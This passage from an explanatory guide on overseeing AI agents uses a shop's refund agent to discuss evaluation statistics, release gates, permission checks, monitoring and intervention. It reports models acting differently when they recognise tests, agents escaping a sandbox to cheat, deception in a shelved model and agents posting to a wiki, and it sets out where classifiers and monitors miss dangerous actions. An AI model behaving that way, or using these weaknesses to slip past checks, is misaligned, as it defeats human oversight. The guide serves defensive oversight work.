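Here r is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and s is the share of bad replies that it fails. In the shop's table, r is 166/168 and s is 18/32, so the corrected rate is 88 per cent. The formula still works if the mix changes, as long as r and s stay the same. Lee and colleagues give an example of the shop's kind of problem, in which a judge that passes 30 per cent of bad answers and fails 10 per cent of good ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent and understates it when the true figure is above that.

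The second formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge barely distinguishes good replies from bad. Fiedler also warns against assuming that r and s are the same for every model. In a case study on biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, and applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The shop should label a new sample for each version it tests.

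### Dividing a labelling budget

The shop has several tasks to test and limited time for labelling. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, show how to divide the labels between tasks so that the total error, weighted by importance, is as small as possible. The number of labels for each task should be proportional to

√(w × A / c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one label, and A is the variation in human verdicts that remains after making the best use of the judge. A is small if people nearly always give the same verdict or the judge predicts their verdicts well. The square root appears because each extra label on a task helps less than the one before.

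With 11 hours of labelling time, the shop might get this result:

| Task | w | A | Minutes per label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions | 4 | 0.09 | 4 | 90 |
| Reading photographs | 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 240 |
| Answers from the help pages | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 60 |

Giving each task 110 labels would take the same 11 hours. The rule could match the precision of this equal split in about eight and a half hours.

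A is unknown before labelling starts, so Ye and colleagues begin with three labels per task, estimate A from them, and then repeatedly label the task where another label would reduce the error most relative to its cost. They add an allowance for uncertainty so that a task whose first three labels happened to agree isn't neglected.

In simulations with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer labels than an equal split that used the same correction. On a real survey with 68 questions, where a model predicted people's answers, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent. The survey results are probably the better guide for most teams, although neither experiment involved judging an agent's work. A team with three tasks can get most of the benefit by giving more labels to the important tasks where the judge does badly.

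More labels can't remove all disagreement. When people in the survey answered the same questions again, their agreement with their earlier answers averaged only 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's predictions scored 0.76.

### Tools for reading trajectories and running tests

Tools for this work differ mainly in where they use people's time.

| Design | What people do | What the software does |
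|---|---|---|
| Annotation protocol (Wang and colleagues) | Define the questions and check the evidence | A model reads whole trajectories, fills in 38 fields and cites the steps |
| EvalGen (Shankar and colleagues) | Grade a sample and edit the criteria | Writes candidate checks and keeps those that match the grades |
| Confidence routing (Pan and colleagues) | Read doubtful outputs and a random sample of the rest | A judge scores its confidence in each response |
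| ProofAgent Harness | Set goals, scoring rules and difficult cases in advance | Runs the conversations, scores them and writes a report |

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls the last arrangement "Human-on-the-Bridge". For the refund agent, the support worker might describe the returns policy and suggest a test with a customer who claims a manager has already approved the refund. One model then plays this customer over several turns. Several model judges with different priorities score the finished conversation and vote again if they disagree. The test report links each score to particular turns so the engineer can check it.

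This saves experts a lot of reading, and the same tests can run on every version. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool, so independent trials would be useful. Criteria drift is a more basic problem for the design, because experts who only set up tests never see the outputs that would change their minds about what to test. The support worker should still read a random 20 or 30 conversations from each run, especially early on.

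A simple table can help with that reading. EvalGen shows outputs in rows and checks in columns, and all nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were interested in this view. Most looked down a column for outputs that had failed a check, which reveals false alarms. Only one inspected the table row by row, which would reveal bad outputs that had passed every check. A team building its own viewer could put a few outputs that passed every check at the top each day, with a button to turn any of them into a test case.

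### Failures too rare for the sample

If the agent fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year in 110,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,650 |
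| 3,000 | 0.1% | 110 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11 |

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 refunds has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 trials. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the shop would need about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,750 if one does.

These figures hold only if the checks catch every failure. If the only check is a judge that catches 56 per cent of bad replies, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a weaker limit of 0.18 per cent. The trials must also differ from one another, because repeating one conversation 3,000 times provides little evidence about others.

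Targeted testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 2 per cent of refund requests ask for money the customer has already received. If the agent handles 300 varied requests of this kind correctly, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 per cent, so this fault would affect at most 0.02 per cent of all refund requests. Random testing would need about 15,000 trials without a failure to support the same limit. But targeted tests cover only the faults somebody has thought of. For a disastrous failure, such as emptying the shop's account, a hard limit in the payment tool is better than any realistic number of trials.

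### Models that recognise tests

This arithmetic fails if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, as the experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 did on the coding task labelled as a test. If an agent recognises 80 per cent of 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 600 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The highest plausible failure rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

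The shop can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise. Invented customers called "Test User 7", with no past orders and perfect spelling, are an obvious clue. The engineer can instead replay real conversations with names and addresses changed, or run the new version on copies of live conversations with the payment tool disconnected. The customer in a copied conversation isn't responding to the new version, so this works best for checking one step at a time. The engineer can also give the agent matched cases, half with obvious signs of a test, and compare the failure rates. A large difference would mean the ordinary test results are unreliable, although a small one could mean the agent had recognised both halves as tests.

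An agent may also attack the test itself. Krentsel and colleagues mention that in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into production systems to cheat. The shop should keep its expected answers and grading code where the agent can't reach them, and test with a dummy payment tool.

### Release gates

A release gate works only if somebody can refuse the release. At the shop, that person should be a named release approver who gains nothing from an early launch. The approver and the domain expert set the conditions before anyone sees the results, because a team that has worked on a version for months will find reasons to accept 83 per cent when it had hoped for 85. The software deploys a version only after the approver has signed it off. The head of customer service may overrule a refusal but must record the reasons.

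In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

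OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of test results, which is better evidence of a working release gate than a written policy would be. But the company was applying its own standards to its own model. One blocked launch also doesn't show how many unacceptable models the gate would let through.

For the refund agent, the approver might receive this summary:

| Evidence | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
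| Corrected share of good replies | At least 85%, with a lower bound of at least 80% | 86%, from 82 to 90% |
| Safety questions passed to staff | All of 300 | 300 |
| Repeat claims for money already refunded | None of 300 paid | 3 paid |
| Payment limit and stop button | Both work in a live demonstration | Both work |

The version meets only three of the four conditions, but an average across them would look excellent. The approver does not allow the agent to make payments, but lets it answer questions and recommend refunds to an operator who can see earlier refunds. The engineer can use the three failed cases to repair the fault. The support worker then has to write new repeat claims for the next test, because the engineer has seen the old ones.

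## Deployment: deciding which actions need permission

The engineer fixes the double-refund fault, the new version passes a fresh set of repeat claims, and the release approver agrees to let the agent pay refunds. The shop must now decide which payments need someone's permission. A permission is a decision to let an agent take a particular action or kind of action. A person can make that decision when the action comes up or weeks earlier, or leave it to software.

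### Five ways to control what an agent does

| Method | At the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before each action | An operator approves every refund before the agent pays it | The operator has time to check only a small share of them |
| Approving a plan | For an order with five damaged items, the agent proposes three refunds and two replacements, and the operator approves them together | The agent may depart from the plan |
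| Setting limits in advance | The payment tool rejects anything that takes an order's refunds above €50 | An undeserved €40 refund goes through |
| Isolating the system in a sandbox | The agent runs on a server that can reach its four tools and nothing else | The payment tool still moves real money |
| Letting an automated check decide | A second model compares each refund with the customer's messages and the returns policy, and blocks those that don't fit | The second model makes mistakes too |

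A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of Claude Code's manual, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what an action can affect once it runs, from permission settings, which determine whether the agent asks before acting. If a fraudster persuades the refund agent to post customers' addresses on a website, the sandbox blocks the agent from reaching the website, even if an operator has approved the request by mistake.

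Plan approval works only if a person or software makes the agent follow the plan. When Claude Code users approve a plan, they also choose whether to review each later edit or leave the edits to software. The shop's payment tool could compare every payment with the approved list and send any that isn't on it back to the operator.

Products tend to offer a poor choice between these methods. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly either interrupted users often or used an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. None of the proposed systems fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary software.

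### The Claude Code study

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check called auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, partly because of this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

Users had been approving 97 per cent of prompts about a single action, but they rejected 39 per cent of plans. They probably read plans more carefully. However, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, and people often reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

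By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had also avoided prompts by either switching off permission checks at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically.

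To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

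Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the check both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
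|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company keeps the software check and also has a person approve every command, so that either can stop it, the number of dangerous commands caught rises from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People also missed most of the dangerous commands that the check missed. They caught 6 of them, but would have caught about 16 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting dangerous commands in general.

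This makes it very poor value for the shop to review refunds that its check has already passed. For the €400 refunds with a 2 per cent chance of error, each such review would cost €3 and save about 5 cents on average, if the shop's check and operators performed like those in the study.

Testers also got worse as they worked, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of ordinary prompts, and rejecting prompts at random at that rate would stop 3 per cent of dangerous commands, not far below the testers' later rate. The check's catch rate did not change over the session.

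### How much the study proves

A developer working on a live project might be more careful than the testers, who had nothing to lose, and would know which database holds real customers' orders. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The testers would have had to catch 6.5 times as many commands to match the check, so the artificial project is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

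The decline over a session is less certain because Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic also sells the product and designed the check. It published no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so the result doesn't show how much harmless work the check would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approval. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He thinks the check would probably miss an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a helper program, which then steals the user's data.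 The download command would look routine to any reviewer.

Two outside groups tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with permission checks switched off, so this test mostly measured the models' own resistance.

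Anthropic's comparison of real use is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company used a model to grade harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, and cautious people may well choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if both modes were equally safe. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

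Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. This makes sense only if people who examine a few important actions catch far more than 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. They may, since they have more time for each action and a reason to care, but the experiment tested people clicking through a stream of prompts. A team that relies on careful review should therefore run its own seeded-flaw test.

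### How the automated check works

Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that users or their employers have written. It then allows ordinary edits to project files and actions that only read information. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to a second model called a classifier.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. At the shop, the input to the equivalent check would include the customer's messages and the proposed €45 refund, but not the agent's assurance that the claim is valid. It would also need to include the order record, which should come straight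 from the shop's database.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In an early evaluation, the full check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people catch things that the check misses.

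In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a model could easily mistake a customer's message, "please sort out my order", for consent to cancel the items that haven't shipped yet.

Telling the check what the user has authorised can greatly reduce its errors. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three products on recorded actions that went beyond the user's request. Claude Code's check missed 67 per cent of them, Codex's 92 per cent and Qwen Code's 80 per cent. With an explicit statement of scope, the misses fell to 8 per cent for Claude Code, 20 to 26 per cent for Codex and 20 per cent for Qwen Code. Wrong blocks also fell, to 2 or 3 per cent. Using a stronger model from the same company did not reduce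 misses for Codex or Qwen Code. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, but the original miss rates are a reason not to expect an 89 per cent catch rate everywhere. The shop could give its check a line such as "This conversation concerns the kettle on order 4417" and let it block refunds for anything else.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. The refund agent should instead queue the conversation for the morning shift, because a customer is waiting for an answer.

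### What people still decide

People still choose which actions the agent must never take and which always need a permission prompt. Anthropic advises organisations to put absolute prohibitions in centrally managed settings, which block an action before the classifier sees it. A user can also tell Claude "don't deploy this until I've looked", and the classifier will treat that as a limit. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, and the software shortens long conversations, so the instruction may be lost. A shop that wants to prohibit refunds on gift cards should therefore put that rule in the payment tool.

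*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes where some of Anthropic's customers keep human review. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. These are a vendor's success stories and give no catch rates, but all three people kept control of actions that affect other people or live systems.

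Writing rules in advance is harder than it sounds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In another, a model decided which actions needed approval, and in the third, users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

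| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. All the actions involving private data were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any requested action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

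Nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them. A team's "ask" rule therefore sets no limit unless the person who answers is good at refusing. The shop's €50 limit settles hundreds of cases a day that "ask an operator if the claim looks odd" would leave undecided.

### How experienced users supervise agents

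Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still required approval for most actions by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. Nobody measured how many harmful actions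 the interruptions prevented.

The study also used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because the model sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement fell as the work became harder to follow, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex.

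Nearly half of these calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results before anyone depends on them, but the refund agent's customers see its mistakes immediately. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval for every action, but to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its later experiment supports the advice against requiring approval for every action. The advice to focus on monitoring and intervention still needs evidence that people who watch an agent notice what goes wrong.

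### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Anthropic's study gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The operator could never check all of the refund agent's replies, so the shop can't require approval for every irreversible action. It also has to consider how much harm a mistake could do.

| | The shop can undo it | The shop can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | Run without asking: looking up an order, store credit of up to €50 | Run after an automated check: ordinary replies, card refunds of up to €50 |
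| A mistake costs a lot | Run and alert an operator at once: taking a faulty kettle off sale | Wait for a person: larger card refunds, an email to 40,000 customers |

Small card refunds are in the right-hand column even though the shop holds them overnight, because a hold helps only if somebody reviews them before the money leaves. The daily limit on unapproved refunds still applies. Actions the agent never needs don't belong in the table. If it never needs to delete a customer's account, for example, the engineer should leave out the tool for doing so.

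Some cases can move between cells. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The shop could use one when the agent takes a product off sale, if an operator is on shift to see the countdown.

Before launch, the operations manager should count how many actions will wait for a person. If 30 refunds a day exceed the approval limit, checking them takes three hours, one more than the operator has. The shop can pay for the extra hour or raise the limit and accept more losses. Otherwise, the operator will have to rush the checks, and the approvals will be worth little.

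### What an approval screen must show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters what the reviewer sees on screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

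They gave 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

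Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to help further, but after adjustment the difference in unsafe approvals could range from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. This arrangement did not help with violations that depended on several steps in sequence, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Even with the barest screen, people stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests were unsafe, which gave people reason to stay alert.

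Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the user's original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect with earlier steps, and linking each claim to evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a prompt should show whether the user can recover from a mistake. For the customer who reported a broken kettle on Monday and a broken toaster on Wednesday, the operator's screen might look like this:

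```
Rule       No more than €50 per order without approval
Action     Pay €30 to the card that paid for order 4417
Effect     Refunds on this order rise from €35 to €65
Evidence   [customer's messages] [toaster photo] [Monday's refund]
Missing    Courier's record for the second parcel
Undo       An operator can cancel until 07:00 tomorrow

[Approve]  [Refuse this payment]  [Refuse all payments on this order]
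```

The payment tool and the order database should fill in these lines, because the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake. The "Missing" line keeps the operator from assuming that a gap in the record means nothing is wrong. The last button matters because agents tend to try a workaround after a refusal, which in this case could be a payment of €15.

A clear statement of the effect can also mislead. If the database has lost Monday's refund, the screen will show a total of €30, and a busy operator will probably believe it. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary. The shop can find out by including a few wrong summaries in its seeded-flaw tests, with the correct figures one click away in the evidence.

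## Deployment: monitoring a live system and stepping in

Most of the refund agent's work never appears on an approval screen, so the shop needs another way to notice faults. Monitoring means checking a live system's activity soon enough to limit the harm from a fault. It overlaps with three other activities.

| Activity | When it happens | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Before an action | The payment tool holds a refund that takes an order above €50 |
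| Logging | During the action | Software stores the messages, the order record and the tool calls |
| Monitoring | During the action or soon after | Software checks each conversation, and an operator reads the ones it flags |
| Audit | Weeks or months later | A reviewer examines a quarter's refunds, and whether the monitoring worked |

A team that uses a monitoring service still needs its own log of what its agents do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a service that checks whether agents are following users' instructions. An alert from this service means only that somebody should look at what the agent did. It gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript, and the alerts don't form a complete audit history.

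### One case from log entry to new test

On 10 June, the shop's courier starts writing dates with the month first. On 20 June, a customer reports a broken €38 lamp that arrived on 5 June. The delivery date in the courier's record is 06/05, which the agent reads as 6 May. It concludes that the customer has missed the 30-day limit and advises an operator to refuse the claim. The operator reads the date the same way and refuses.

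1. The log keeps the customer's messages, the courier's record and the agent's reason.
2. An automated monitor flags the conversation because the supposed delivery date is earlier than the day the shop sent the parcel.
3. Sorting software groups this flag with 11 similar ones and puts the group at the top of the queue, because customers are losing money.
4. A second operator reads three of the cases and calls the engineer, who discovers the courier's change.
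5. The operations manager pauses every decision that depends on a delivery date, and the engineer makes the order tool spell out the month.
6. Staff search the log back to 10 June, find nine customers whom the shop wrongly refused, and write to them with an apology and the money.
7. The support worker adds ambiguous dates to the test cases.

Without the log, the shop could repair the fault but not find the nine customers. Telling them is also the easiest step to skip, because the system is working again by then. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then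 promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

### How much people read

The best public figures on monitoring concern the agents that AI companies use internally. Pistillo and colleagues collected them from the companies' own publications. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's reporting implies that 1 to 10 in every 100,000 of its internal coding trajectories were escalated for review.

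At Anthropic, a second round of automated filtering removes apparent false positives before researchers see anything, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The monitoring did not cover all use of agents, but Anthropic has since extended it to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and they don't count staff who notice something odd in their own agent's work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed that as a separate channel, along with checks on proposed code changes and reports from outside users. The percentages also don't show how many real problems people miss. If one in 1,000 of the unread flags at Anthropic were a real problem, about 100 real problems a week would go unread. The company could estimate the number by having people read a random sample of these flags, but even if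 all 300 flags in a sample were harmless, the real rate could plausibly be 1 per cent, or 1,000 missed problems a week.

### Three delays

The time from a harmful action to its remedy has three parts: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate them with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

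Nearly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a person had started looking. A monitor that worked instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes. The timings don't show whether the reviewer spent those hours investigating or trying to find someone with the authority to end the run. A team can prevent that search by letting the first reviewer pause a system at once and leaving the decision to restart it to someone more senior.

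Even a fast monitor is too slow to prevent many actions. The median stretch of work without human intervention in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By January 2026, about one stretch in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. A flag after 15 minutes would come too late for most of this work, though it could still help prevent the next mistake. The shop holds card refunds overnight, so it can review the day's flags before sending the money.

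An incident can go unflagged for months if nobody is monitoring the activity. In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million old transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests, and selected 9.2 million for closer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found a January incident only in August. In a critical letter, the office of US Representative Casar instead dates the earliest incident to April and says it went undetected for about three months. The office also says Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

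The victim of an attack by AI agents sometimes notices it before the agents' developer does. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an attack on 16 July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* recounts. A monitored system therefore needs an address where outsiders can report trouble and someone who reads the reports.

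### A backlog of 5,000 flags

Suppose an incident produces 5,000 flags and the reviewers can read 50 a week. Reading them all would take 100 weeks, and only if nothing else arrived. In general, the time needed is

weeks = backlog / (cases read per week − new cases per week)

If 40 new cases arrived each week, the reviewers would need 500 weeks, or almost ten years. Pistillo and colleagues, who use the example of 5,000 flags, accept that people could work faster in an emergency but think it's unclear whether they could keep up with a severe one.

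Reading every flag in order is usually a mistake, because flags from one incident often share a cause. If the date fault had produced 300 flags, the operator would have needed 15 days to read them all at two hours a day. But reading three was enough to find the cause, and a search of the log could then find the other affected customers. Grouping similar flags fails when they look alike but have different causes, so the operator should read a few of the least typical flags in each group as well as the most typical ones.

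The shop should also decide in advance what to do when the queue grows too long. Lowering the €50 limit would send more cases to the same operator. Holding card refunds for a second night would give the operator more time without adding work, although honest customers would wait longer for their money.

### Jobs and interfaces for overseers

Someone who reads flagged conversations every day needs a job they can keep doing well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they looked for the AI's weak points or concentrated on borderline grades.

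The groups then designed their ideal screens on paper. They wanted to understand their own role, see how the AI reached its decisions, make a meaningful contribution, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. The researchers drew twelve design considerations from these wishes and SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, and is autonomous, relational and tolerable. Because the screens existed only on paper, the exercise could not show whether they would help overseers catch more errors.

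Faas and colleagues tried some of these ideas on the eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for a term. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes.

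| Change | What tutors could do or see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Valued; made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Post a conversation for other tutors to discuss | Valued; created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
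| Student messaging | Write to the student concerned | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | See the assistant change in response to their feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted it to happen continuously |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Ratings of connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though the tutors praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made the tutors notice what the job still lacked. With eight people, three weeks and no comparison group, the ratings can't show what caused either change. They also measure how the work felt rather than how many bad answers the tutors caught.

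The filter could even make oversight worse if everyone picks the interesting conversations. At the shop, operators could choose some of their cases after finishing a randomly assigned batch. A short weekly message would also help with the problem the tutors never solved. For example, it could tell the operator who called the engineer that nine customers got their money back as a result.

One tutor also realised that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Even a better interface can only show overseers where they disagree, so someone in charge has to set the standard.

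### Stopping, pausing, undoing and handing over

An operator who finds a fault can intervene in four ways, and each can do harm in the wrong situation.

| Intervention | What it does | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Ends the agent's work for good | The agent is halfway through linked steps, such as cancelling an order before placing its replacement |
| Pausing | Holds the work so that it can continue later | Somebody needs an answer now, or the facts will change before the agent resumes |
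| Undoing | Reverses what the agent did | Someone has already relied on the result, or the reversal repeats the original mistake |
| Handing over | Gives the case to a person | The person lacks the time, the skill or the history of the case |

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI warns builders that an action may be complete before OpenAI's monitoring flags a concern, and that the software offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. The agent may also still be running when an alert lists a request as paused. OpenAI advises builders to send no further actions, keep the records, and have a responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The shop's operator should therefore check the payment records before telling a customer that a refund has been cancelled.

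A pause can be risky. If the operator pauses every conversation because of the date fault, a customer who has just written that their kettle is giving off sparks gets no reply. Pausing only the decisions that depend on dates avoids this. When the agent resumes, it should look up the order again, since a colleague may have paid the refund in the meantime.

Undoing an action requires as much care as taking it. If the shop automatically reversed every refund the monitor flagged, it would take money from honest customers whenever the monitor was wrong. Some of them may already have spent their store credit on a replacement.

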